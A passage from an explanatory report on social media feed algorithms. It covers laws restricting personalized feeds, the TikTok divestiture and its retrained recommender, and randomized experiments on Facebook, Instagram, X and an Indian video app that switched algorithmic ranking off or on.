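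The experiments also did not show that the reordered feeds benefit users. In the blinded comparisons, participants identified the reordered feed in 76 percent of trials when it followed one of their strongest values and in 63 percent when they set the weights themselves, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. People may recognize a feed as caring without becoming more caring or more content after a month of reading it.

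### Restrictions and off switches

Legislators have mostly chosen simpler rules. New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 restricts feeds that use information about a user or device to select posts. A platform must establish that the user is an adult or obtain a parent's consent before providing such a feed. It also needs separate consent to send minors notifications about these feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. Search results and feeds based on followed accounts can fall outside the restriction.

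New York announced its final rules on July 28, 2026 (Vielkind, 2026, *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*). They are due to take effect on January 25, 2027. NetChoice, a technology trade group, sued on November 23 to stop them (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules*, 2026).

California also passed a law against "addictive feeds" for minors in 2024. NetChoice challenged it too, but in September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block its limits on feeds. The law requires platforms to check users' ages from January 2027.

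Australia has proposed letting users over 16 choose whether their default feed includes personalized recommendations. The government released draft legislation for targeted consultation on September 8, 2026. Platforms would have to notify new and existing users and offer them the choice, and fines could reach A$109 million, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026). Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts would have preferred a law that made personalized content opt-in.

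The default could matter more than whether users have a choice. According to internal Meta figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only 0.72 percent of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to turn the option on, but 35 percent left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. Australia's notification would probably reach more people than a switch deep in a menu, since one platform increased the use of its controls by up to tenfold by making them more prominent.

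The main argument against all these laws is that removing personalization also removes its benefits. *NY's Digital Bills Could Make Things Worse For Teens*, by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, gives the example of a teenager applying to college who would no longer get posts about admissions by default. It adds that platforms might find it harder to keep self-harm and eating disorder content out of feeds. The reformers partly agree. In *Fixing the Feeds*, written for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Cooper and Arnao (2025) warn that chronological feeds can increase exposure to abuse and reward people who post constantly.

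New York's rule, however, is much easier to enforce than a duty to maximize long-term value, because an inspector needs to know which data a feed uses, not whether it serves a teenager's considered goals. The two approaches also overlap, since the institute's fallback for minors whose preferences are unknown is a non-personalized feed.

### Who decides what is good for users

Opponents of a value-based objective can argue that wellbeing has no agreed measure. The model bill formally avoids this problem by relying on what users say they value, but a platform could still choose a flattering metric. In a 2018 holdout test, according to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook's switch that year to "meaningful social interactions" raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 percent. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing from a six-month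 holdout. Facebook could have published the first result as proof of long-term value, even though the new ranking also increased the reach of posts that provoked outrage.

Broad measures of wellbeing also respond very little to changes in ranking. Effects are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. A standard approximation gives the number of survey answers needed to detect an effect reliably:

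answers per group ≈ 16 ÷ effect²

Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations requires about 6,400 answers from each group, and detecting an effect of 0.01 requires 160,000. If 2 percent of users respond, the platform would have to ask 8 million people in each group to detect the smaller effect, which only large platforms can do. It is better to measure something narrower. Platforms have reduced unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, for example, while improving wellbeing in general is much harder. They should also report results for vulnerable groups, since a 1 percent average effect may be a 10 percent effect on a tenth of users.

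Sparse data are a weakness of surveys, but random surveys are harder for activists to manipulate than likes. Activists can flood a post with reactions, but they cannot choose to be in the survey sample. Creators may still learn which kinds of posts the prediction model favors, and companies can influence the answers through wording. On a five-point scale, most people give posts a 4 or 5, and "worth your time" is a low bar. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can search for an innocuous question whose results justify a more controversial demotion. An auditor should therefore examine the wording of the questions and any versions the company tried and dropped.

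The model bill names no favored content, so the objection that the state would be judging what is good for people applies less to it than to China's rules. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, defended the opt-out plan in similar terms: "This is not about giving government control. It's about giving people control" (InDaily's *Aussies given chance to opt-out of tech giant algorithms* (2026)). But officials would still have influence under the model bill. The attorney general could define what counts as user-provided data, and a court might have to decide whether a metric reflects long-term value. The state's role is larger for children, because someone must decide how far a 13-year-old's stated wishes should govern the feed. If adults overrule those wishes for the child's own good, they are applying a standard of welfare that the bill does not define.

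### Ranking as protected speech

In the United States, the most immediate obstacle is the First Amendment. NetChoice argues that New York is interfering with how platforms arrange speech, and that age checks burden adults who want to keep their personalized feeds. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated compiling a feed according to a platform's own content standards as expressive activity. It did not decide whether this also applies to feeds that respond solely to users' behavior.

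This distinction would give a platform facing regulation a reason to emphasize its editorial standards, because a feed that simply predicts clicks may have weaker protection than one that reflects a company's judgment about quality. The Knight-Georgetown Institute tries to avoid this problem by separating the optimization of a recommender from content moderation, but the two are hard to separate in practice. When YouTube lowers the score of a tabloid-style video, it is both adjusting a ranking formula and making an editorial judgment.

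*Recommender Systems as Commercial Speech*, by West, Novelli and colleagues, proposes a different legal framing, which treats recommender systems as commercial speech. American courts generally allow more regulation of commercial speech, such as advertising, than of political speech. The argument fits a feed designed to sell attention to advertisers better than a news app whose editors help choose the stories.

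The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Introducing Model Legislation for Better Algorithmic Feeds* concedes that there is "no guarantee" that courts would uphold laws based on its model. The institute wrote the bill so that legislators can adopt its parts separately and the rest survives if a court strikes one down. The required default is probably the part most vulnerable to a legal challenge, because it dictates what a feed must maximize. Without it, the disclosures and holdouts could still show that a year of changes had left users less satisfied, but the company would be free to keep those changes.

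## The United States and control of TikTok's algorithm

A law the US Congress passed in April 2024 forced a change in who controls TikTok's recommender. It included no rule about what the recommender should optimize or what users should see, so a new owner could have complied without changing any ranking weights. The Better Feeds model bill, by contrast, would dictate what a feed must maximize without regulating who owns it.

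### The law and the Supreme Court

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act makes it illegal to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States while ByteDance controls it. App stores and hosting companies that break the law face fines of up to $5,000 per user, as the reporter Charlie Savage noted. TikTok has 170 million American users, so the fines could reach $850 billion.

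TikTok could avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture". The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out the two conditions, and the president decides whether they are met. A foreign adversary must no longer control the app, and the American business must have no operational relationship with ByteDance, including "cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm". One test of control is whether owners from an adversary country hold a stake of 20 percent or more.

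Supporters of the law feared that the Chinese government could collect Americans' data or use the feed to manipulate public opinion. They did not have to show that either had happened. According to Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga*, American policymakers cared about whether ByteDance's position made such interference possible rather than how likely it was.

On January 17, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland*. The justices relied on the danger to users' data and did not decide whether the fear of a manipulated feed would have justified the law by itself. The ruling therefore does not establish that China had influenced what Americans saw.

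TikTok then disappeared from American app stores for 26 days, according to *TikTok on the Clock*, a law review article. President Trump chose not to enforce the ban, and the Department of Justice told Apple in a letter that Apple had broken no law and that the government was giving up any claims against it. In September 2025, Trump signed an executive order that accepted a planned joint venture as a qualified divestiture.

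### The joint venture

The new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, began operating in January 2026. Silver Lake's announcement, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, names three managing investors with 15 percent each: the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment firm MGX. ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent, just under the legal limit. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors were to hold another 30.1 percent, according to a company memo described by Fortune (2025). Americans hold most of the seven board seats, and TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew, has one of the others.

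ByteDance still owns the algorithm's intellectual property and licenses a copy to the venture, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service analysis. TikTok's global business still runs advertising and e-commerce in the United States. The announcement does not specify a ranking objective, and the memo promised users "the same experience as today".

Critics doubt that a license is compatible with the ban on cooperation. FDD (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, notes that Justice Neil Gorsuch read the law as preventing any American entity from cooperating with ByteDance on running the algorithm. Senator Edward Markey (2026), who had opposed the law as rushed, wrote to the venture in May that the arrangement violated the law's spirit, if not its letter. A one-time copy of the code would leave ByteDance with much less influence than continuing updates would, but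 the terms of the license are not public.

The table sets the venture's main safeguards beside some of Markey's questions.

| Safeguard | What it could affect | Markey's question |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the algorithm on US user data | Predictions of what users will do | Which models, with what data and by when? |
| Keep the algorithm in Oracle's US cloud | Who has access to the system | What data will flow back to ByteDance? |
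| Review source code with Oracle's help | Detection of hidden rules | Is the first review complete? |
| Decide moderation policy in the US | Which posts stay up | Does ByteDance license the moderation software? |

The executive branch has treated the matter as settled. In July 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that a 2022 ban on TikTok on federal devices no longer applied. On August 10 the White House budget director, Russell Vought (2026), told agencies in *Rescission of M-23-13* that employees could use the app. The lawyers reasoned partly that ByteDance had not "developed" the current app, because the venture was retraining the algorithm, the app's most important component. Their evidence was a March 6 letter from the venture's own general counsel. The opinion's summary describes the algorithm as already revised, but the passage the opinion quotes from the letter describes retraining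 as still under way.

The lawyers also focused on leaks of government data, because they thought the 2022 ban was meant to prevent them. Their opinion is therefore weak evidence about the other concern, that someone in China could change what Americans see.

### What retraining and code review can do

Retraining changes a recommender's predictions, but it does not necessarily change the weights given to those predictions or the rules applied after scoring. In a hypothetical case, a hidden rule halves the score of every video about Tibet. The rule cuts one such video's score from 10 to 5, so it ranks below a cooking video that scores 8. The venture then retrains its models on American data, and they predict more interest in the Tibet video. Its initial score rises to 12, but the rule cuts this to 6, so the cooking video still ranks first.

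A bias can also survive in the training data. If the old feed rarely showed Americans videos about Tibet, the records contain few reactions to them, and a model trained on those records is unlikely to recommend more. The venture could address this by showing a small random sample of videos, regardless of how the model scores them, and learning from the reactions. *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) warns that influence could be so embedded in the algorithm that retraining on American data would not remove it. It adds that the license might even forbid the venture from changing content controls that Chinese law requires.

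Code review is better suited to finding an explicit rule like the one in the example, but TikTok's software has an estimated two billion lines of code, according to a 2024 court declaration by a Justice Department official that Markey cites. The official reported Oracle's estimate that a review would take three years. By then ByteDance's engineers would have changed much of the code. The official also argued that a review could not establish that TikTok would use its features only for ordinary commercial purposes. A tool that demotes spam can demote criticism of a government if someone changes the list of terms it looks for. A neural network's learned preferences consist of millions of numbers that reviewers can't read line by line, so they have to test how the system behaves.

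Updates create another difficulty. Markey imagines ByteDance supplying a malicious update labeled as an urgent security fix. The venture would have to either release it quickly with little review or leave users exposed while reviewers checked it.

### Claims of Chinese government influence

The best-known evidence for the feared harm comes from the Network Contagion Research Institute, an American research group. In December 2023 it reported a strong possibility that TikTok amplified or suppressed content according to the Chinese government's interests. It released a second report in 2024, shortly before an appeals court heard TikTok's case. For that report, the institute compared how TikTok, Instagram and YouTube handled subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, and surveyed users about their views of China.

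The institute concluded that TikTok's algorithms consistently amplify content favorable to the Party and suppress criticism, and that much of the favorable content comes from state-linked media and influencers. It also found that heavy TikTok users viewed China more favorably, which it called a sign of "successful indoctrination". But it described its findings as strong circumstantial evidence and "not definitive proof of state orchestration".

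According to the institute's account, the Justice Department also acknowledged in the court case that covert manipulation by the Chinese government would be hard to prove. The institute quotes testimony by Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, that such manipulation "would be difficult to detect". These statements weaken any claim that the government had proved its case, though a lack of proof means less when the manipulation is designed to be hidden.

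The institute's argument is weakest where it infers manipulation by one platform from a difference between platforms. As with the Bilibili study in China, the supply of videos matters. If 40 percent of the videos about Xinjiang that TikTok shows are critical of the Chinese government, compared with 60 percent on Instagram, the gap may only reflect what people post on each app. The two apps attract different creators and audiences, and state-linked accounts may post more on one of them. Comparing matched videos on TikTok itself would be a stronger test.

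Unlike a randomized experiment, the survey cannot show that the feed changed anybody's mind, because it compared heavy and light TikTok users at one moment. People choose how much they watch, and heavy users may differ from light users in age, politics or interest in Chinese culture. Someone who already likes Chinese food and travel videos, for example, may spend more time on the app because it offers so many.

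### The 2024 election audit

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) controlled their comparisons much better in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, but they studied American parties rather than Chinese influence. Each week from late April to early November 2024, they created 21 TikTok accounts operated by software. Nine accounts first watched up to 400 videos aligned with the Democrats, and another nine watched up to 400 aligned with the Republicans. Each group of nine had three accounts in New York, three in Texas and three in Georgia. The remaining three accounts, all in Georgia, skipped this step.

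After a day of this training, each account spent six days on the For You page, watching ten videos at a time with an hour's pause between batches. The researchers started 567 runs over 27 weeks. They excluded many because TikTok detected the software, the internet connection failed or an account in a matched pair saw too few videos. The remaining 323 runs produced about 284,000 recommendations. The researchers ran the transcripts through three language models and used a vote among the outputs to classify whether each video was political and which party it supported or attacked.

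Republican-trained accounts received about 11.8 percent more content aligned with their own party than Democratic-trained accounts did. Democratic-trained accounts received about 7.5 percent more content from the opposing side. The skew appeared in all three states and came mainly from videos attacking the other party.

Only 23 percent of the distinct videos recommended had transcripts, so the analysis leaves out most of what the accounts saw. Ibrahim and colleagues checked a large sample of the videos without transcripts and found no significant difference in partisan mix. They also registered their plan publicly before analyzing the data, though collection was nearly over by then. The audit is good evidence of a skew in what these accounts were shown.

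The study does not establish why the skew existed. The researchers identified 75 Republican-aligned channels and 56 Democratic-aligned ones, and the leading Republican channels had higher median follower and like counts. The skew persisted after the researchers accounted for likes, views, shares, comments and followers. But outsiders cannot see how long real users watch each video, which is one of TikTok's main signals. If people watched attacks on Democrats for 24 seconds on average and equally popular attacks on Republicans for 20, a recommender built to maximize watch time would favor the attacks on Democrats without any information about party.

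The audience could have a similar effect. If many people who watch Democratic videos also watch Republican attacks, perhaps to argue with them, software that bases recommendations on what similar users watch will recommend those attacks to a new Democratic-trained account. It would be less likely to recommend Democratic attacks to Republican-trained accounts if fewer Republicans watched them.

During the campaign, Trump publicly opposed banning TikTok, so the company may have had a motive. But a deliberate boost and users' habits could produce the same feed. To tell them apart, investigators would need the ranking code and weights, records of manual interventions, and internal messages about those interventions. Even proof that the company intended the skew would not show that the Chinese government ordered it.

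### Before and after the change of control

No published study appears to have compared TikTok's American feed before and after January 2026. The closest, *Decoding the Legalese* (2026), scores TikTok's 2024 and 2026 privacy policies and finds a decline in transparency and user protection, mainly because the new policy no longer limits other companies in the corporate group to remote data access "as needed". This finding is relevant to concerns about data, but the study doesn't show how the feed is ranked.

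People now suspect the new owners too. MacCarthy and Schonander mention accusations that TikTok throttled videos about immigration raids, Jeffrey Epstein and the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. A drop in views after the handover could be due to a changed rule, a technical fault or fading public interest, and a creator cannot tell which from one account's figures.

The election audit might have become a useful baseline, but stronger bot detection stopped it after November 11, 2024. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to continue past the January 2025 inauguration and the government's action against TikTok. Repeating their script now would compare a presidential campaign with a different political period. It would also not address the original concern unless researchers added accounts trained on subjects such as Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang.

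A sound comparison would need recordings from several dates before the handover, because the findings of one-time TikTok audits go out of date quickly. If the share of videos critical of the Chinese government normally moved between 1 and 3 percent from month to month, a rise from 2 to 3 percent after the sale would mean little. It would also need accounts in a country where TikTok's ownership did not change, such as Britain, trained in the same way and recorded on the same dates:

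estimated effect = change in the US feed − change in the British feed

If the critical share rose from 2 to 3 percent in the United States and from 2 to 2.6 percent in Britain, the estimate would be 0.4 percentage points. Subtracting the British increase removes worldwide changes, such as a surge of videos after a crisis in Taiwan, as long as they affect both countries equally. The estimate would still combine the effects of retraining, new moderation policies and any new weights.

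Nobody can now record the old feed, so outsiders depend on data that someone happened to save. If the venture has kept the version it received from ByteDance, it could use the old and new software to rank the same videos for the same users and publish the differences. MacCarthy and Schonander want vetted researchers to have access like that provided by Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. They also want an independent annual report on the separation from ByteDance and on content of interest to the Chinese government.

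The venture's security chief, Will Farrell, was to testify before a House committee on September 15, according to *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House* (Rozen, 2026), but the company pulled out of a planned appearance. Its representatives are now due to discuss possible Chinese influence on the algorithm at a public roundtable on December 15, according to Kommersant's *The Information* (2026), a Russian summary of the American outlet's report. It would be useful to ask them when each retrained model went into use, because researchers need those dates to compare the algorithm's behavior before and after retraining.

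## Experiments that switched the algorithmic feed off or on

Researchers can't rerun TikTok's old American feed, but they have randomly assigned people on other platforms to feeds with or without personalized ranking. These experiments also test the most common legal remedy, the option of a feed without personalization, which China and the EU require.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that academics ran on Facebook and Instagram with their owner, Meta, during the 2020 US presidential election. From September 24 to December 23, a randomly chosen group of consenting users got a chronological feed, while a control group kept the default ranking. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's school of public affairs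 (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

Meta paid for the research, and some of its employees were co-authors. According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the lead academic authors had the final say over the text.

The participants were heavy users. Those with the algorithmic feed spent 73 percent more time per day than the average monthly user in the United States, and those with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more. The chronological feed therefore cut daily use by about 21 percent (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79).

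Chronological order also changed what users saw. The table shows each kind of content's average share of the feed and how much chronological order raised or lowered that share.

| Content | Facebook share | Change on Facebook | Instagram share | Change on Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

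The changes are relative, so content from untrustworthy sources rose from 2.6 to about 4.4 percent of the Facebook feed. But people also spent less time on Facebook. If they scrolled at their usual speed, they saw about a third more content from untrustworthy sources in total and about 9 percent less political content, even though the political share of the feed rose. A regulator who wanted less political content could call the change a failure if the rule measured its share of the feed, or a success if the rule measured the total people saw.

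Engagement ranking probably explains why the chronological feed reduced uncivil content but increased untrustworthy content. Uncivil posts tend to provoke comments, which raise their predicted engagement. A chronological feed removes that advantage, but it also removes any penalty the platform has given a source for spreading falsehoods, and it favors accounts that post often.

After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in political knowledge, in how divided they were on issues, or in affective polarization (the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other).

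Other experiments in the same project produced similar results. When researchers removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, people saw less than half as much political news and 30.6 percent less content from untrustworthy sources, but polarization did not change significantly. Those people did know less about the news, so the surveys could detect some effects. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes an experiment that cut exposure to such sources by about 70 percent on both platforms, again without measurable effects on attitudes. However, relatively few users accounted for most of that exposure, so an average across all participants could miss an effect on them.

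Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team, said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. Possible reasons are that three months was too short, that the platforms had already been around for many years, and that people also get political information elsewhere. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research center, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the study showed that the company's algorithms have "no detectable impact on polarisation, political attitudes or beliefs". The experiment could not show that, because it measured only what happened when long-time users of the algorithm stopped using it for three months.

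### The moving control group

In September 2024, *Science* published a critique of the chronological-feed experiment, which had appeared in the same journal. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election. These "break-glass" measures were meant to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. They changed the control group's feed in the middle of the experiment, and the original article did not report them.

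Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta data set to count views of links to more than a thousand news sites. Untrustworthy sites' share of these views was about 24 percent lower from election day until early March 2021 than in the rest of the year they examined. They conclude that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of the difference between the two feeds.

A rough calculation suggests how large that part could be. The emergency period covered a little over half of the experiment. If the emergency measures cut untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24 percent during that time, such content would have made up about 3.0 percent of the ordinary algorithmic feed over the three months instead of 2.6. The chronological feed, at 4.4 percent, would then have raised exposure by about 46 percent instead of 69. This calculation assumes that the emergency measures caused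 the whole drop. It also treats two different metrics as the same, since Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news sites while the original study counted posts from accounts with repeated violations. Even so, the critique seems more likely to shrink the effect than to reverse it.

Random assignment protected the comparison, because both groups lived through the same election and news. But the change in the control group made it less clear what the researchers had compared the chronological feed with. Suppose the ordinary algorithm makes people 2 points more hostile to the other party than a chronological feed does, and the emergency version has no such effect. If the control group spent half the experiment on each version, the average difference might be 1 point, which could be too small to detect. Readers would then conclude that the ordinary algorithm was harmless, although the experiment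 had partly tested a milder one.

Researchers could deal with this by analyzing the periods before and after each change separately, but the exact timing and effect of most of the 63 changes are not public. Bagchi and colleagues note that academics registered their plans in advance, while platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. A company that knows about a study could therefore improve its feed during the study. They do not claim that Meta did this to influence the result.

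Meta told *Science*'s editor-in-chief, H. Holden Thorp, that it had been forthcoming about the measures, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Michael Wagner, an independent observer of the project, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. The original authors replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time and had warned that a different ranking system might have produced different results. They stood by their overall conclusions.

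Thorp thought no correction was warranted but worried about how people would cite the article before the 2024 election, according to a news excerpt in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Thorp and Vinson (2024) wrote in an accompanying editorial, *Context matters in social media*, that the studies showed how complicated such research is.

The experiment is also becoming less informative about today's Facebook. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) estimates that a later ranking update had an immediate, large and lasting effect on the share of political posts in people's feeds, although the number of such posts barely changed. Meta has not repeated the 2020 project. A week before the 2024 election, Senator Markey (2024) asked the company why it had not launched a similar project that year.

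### Switching the algorithm on at X

The Meta experiment only moved people off an algorithmic feed, so it could not show what happens when people start using one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching in both directions in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They did not need X's cooperation because the platform already let users choose between an algorithmic "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab.

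The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov in July 2023. They randomly assigned each person to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them US$2.50 to stay on it and return for a second survey, on average seven weeks later. Of the 4,965 people who completed both surveys, 3,759 had used the algorithmic feed before the study and 1,206 had used the chronological one. The researchers compared people who had started on the same feed, which gave them one experiment on switching the algorithm on and another on switching it off.

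The table gives the percentages for the four resulting groups at the end of the study.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Republican issues among top priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Consider Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
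| Lack a positive view of Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithm on raised the priority that people gave to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime by 4.7 percentage points. This is a difference in average scores, where each person could score 0, a third, two thirds or 1, not the share of people who changed their minds. The share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose by 5.5 points. People also viewed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, less favorably.

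These estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points for policy priorities and from 0.8 to 10.2 for the Trump investigations. Because a study with many questions will produce some differences by chance, Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. The index moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, which is a small effect but one that chance would rarely produce.

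Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these political views and changed the combined index by only 0.02 standard deviations. This comparison had three times as many people as the other, so a small sample can't easily explain the lack of a significant effect.

Neither switch significantly affected party identification or affective polarization, which agrees with the Meta result. If the researchers had measured only these outcomes, they would have concluded that X's algorithm had no political effect. People may hold their party loyalties too firmly for seven weeks of posts to change them, while their opinion of a current investigation is still forming. The shifts occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, and Democrats' views hardly changed.

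### Why switching off did not reverse the effect

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in their algorithmic and chronological feeds. The algorithmic feed contained about 20 percent more conservative posts and 3 percent more liberal posts than the chronological one. Posts by political activists were 27 percent more common in it, and posts by news organizations were 58 percent less common. Its posts also had nearly six times as many likes.

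As with TikTok's skew toward Republican content, user engagement could explain this pattern without any intention to favor one side, but the effect on users is the same either way.

People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative accounts, particularly those of activists. These choices continue to shape the chronological feed after the algorithm is off, so returning to the "Following" tab does not restore the old feed. The extension data provide a fairly direct test of this. Among people who had originally used the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points higher for those assigned to the algorithm than for those who had not switched. This 60 percent difference implies shares of roughly 24 and 15 percent.

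For long-time users of the algorithm, the same process had probably happened before the study began. Switching to the chronological feed gave them more posts from news organizations, but it did not significantly change which accounts they followed. Such earlier exposure may also explain the lack of effects in the Meta experiment, whose participants had used algorithmic feeds for years.

A common way to measure an algorithm's effect is to compare its ranking with a chronological feed. Milli and colleagues did this for Twitter to separate the algorithm's effect from users' own decisions about whom to follow. The comparison measures what ranking adds on a given day, but it understates the algorithm's total effect if past recommendations influenced whom people follow, because the chronological feed then already contains some of that effect.

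Accounts may not fully explain the asymmetry. People could also keep an opinion without seeing more posts that support it. The two groups also differed before the study, because the algorithmic feed was the default and people had to choose the chronological one. Chronological users were slightly older and more likely to be college-educated. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they could not rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control among chronological users.

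A three-stage experiment could settle more of this. Researchers would take people on the chronological feed, switch the algorithm on for a random half, and after seven weeks switch it off again for a random half of those. If the people who returned to the chronological feed still held more conservative views two months later than those who never left it, that would show a lasting effect among people who all started on the same feed.

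The study has other limits. About 85 percent of participants said they had mostly or always used the assigned feed, but the researchers could verify this only for those who ran the extension. X could also have changed its algorithm during the seven weeks without the researchers knowing, a problem the Meta study shared. The results apply to active users of one platform in the summer of 2023.

### A feed without personal tastes in India

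On many video apps, users follow few accounts, so a chronological feed would have little to show them. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, tested a different replacement for the algorithmic feed on TipTop (a pseudonym), a TikTok-like Indian platform with about 200 million monthly users.

TipTop's software represents each user's tastes as a list of numbers and matches it against posts. For 2 million randomly chosen users, the company replaced this list with random numbers close to the average user's, so the software chose posts without using each person's own history. Another 6 million users kept the normal feed as a control group. The experiment ran from February 10 to the end of 2023, and the main analysis covers 231,814 active users of the Hindi-language service.

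Participants had agreed to such tests only by accepting TipTop's terms of service and did not know they were in one. This avoids the problem that volunteers may behave differently from other people, but users had no chance to refuse a feed that might show them more abuse.

In the first month, users with the random feed spent 35 percent less time on the app, a drop of about two and a half hours from seven. They viewed 14 percent fewer posts and 27 percent fewer "toxic" posts, defined as those a Google-developed classifier rated as likely to drive people out of a discussion. Kalra was mainly interested in hatred of India's Muslim minority, though the toxicity measure also captures other abuse.

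If people had viewed fewer posts but in the same mix, views of toxic posts would have fallen by 14 percent, so about half of the reduction appears to come from a change in the mix. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (2026), an announcement of a talk by Kalra, instead attributes the reduction mainly to lower use by people with more interest in toxic posts. This matters for policy because those people may have gone elsewhere. In a follow-up survey, the users who had previously seen the most toxic content reported spending more time on other apps. TipTop's records can't show whether these users saw less hatred overall.

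The averages also combine opposite effects. Among the fifth of users whose feeds had been most toxic, views of toxic posts fell by 49 percent from 38 a month. Among the fifth whose feeds had been least toxic, they rose from 10 to about 13. The personalized algorithm had been filtering out posts these users did not want, and the random feed moved everyone toward the average. A law that required such a feed for everyone would help some users and harm others.

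Users also compensated for the change by becoming 18 percent more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. As a result, the number of toxic posts they shared fell by 20 percent, less than the number they saw. Kalra concludes that fixed preferences explain much of this behavior. Kalra estimates from a model fitted to the data that a 1 percent cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing of them by only 0.16 percent.

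A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups. According to Kalra, the survey was precise enough to rule out effects as small as 5 percentage points. It might still have missed an effect the size of the shift in policy priorities on X, which was 4.7 points.

### What an off switch can change

Replacing the algorithm changed what people saw on all these platforms, but how it changed depended on how the platform had ranked posts before. The chronological feed contained a larger share of political posts than the algorithmic one on Facebook and a smaller share on X. A law that requires a chronological option therefore may not reduce political content or misinformation, but it can ensure that users have a feed that isn't ordered by predictions about them, which some may value for its own sake.

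Laws of this kind usually let people choose their feed, while the experiments assigned them to one. A law's effect on a whole platform therefore depends on how many people switch. If 5 percent of users chose a chronological feed and each spent 21 percent less time on the platform, total time would fall by about 1 percent. The people who switch may also be those who need it least, since someone who searches the settings for a way to turn off recommendations probably already worries about how much time they spend on the app.

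These experiments could not measure whether creators would also post differently if everyone switched. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a chronological feed for all users. On average, each user retweeted 1.5 fewer posts, although engagement rose in about a third of the simulated cases. Users spread their attention more evenly over the accounts they already followed, instead of concentrating on those that similar users favored. But simulated users could see only accounts they had retweeted before, so the simulation leaves out the discovery of new accounts, which was central to the result on X.

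The findings from X suggest that an algorithm can affect whom people follow within weeks, and that switching it off years later leaves those choices in place. Making the non-personalized feed the default for new accounts, as New York plans to do for minors, might therefore have more effect than offering the same option to established users. No experiment has tested this on new users, because the people who switched the algorithm on at X already used the platform.

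A platform could give established users a tool that lists the accounts they followed after an algorithmic recommendation and lets them unfollow any they no longer want. The company has the records to do this, but it would have to decide which follows to attribute to its recommendations. It could offer the tool to a random half of the people who switch to a chronological feed and compare the two groups' feeds and opinions some months later. If the tool changed people's feeds but not their opinions, the followed accounts would explain less of the lasting effect than Gauthier and colleagues suggest.

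## Experiments that reordered feeds from outside the platform

The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X compared an entire ranking algorithm with a chronological feed, so researchers could not tell which kinds of posts affect people. A browser extension lets researchers move one kind of post without changing the rest of the feed. They can do this without the platform's cooperation, which they rarely get, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics.

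### How an extension changes a feed

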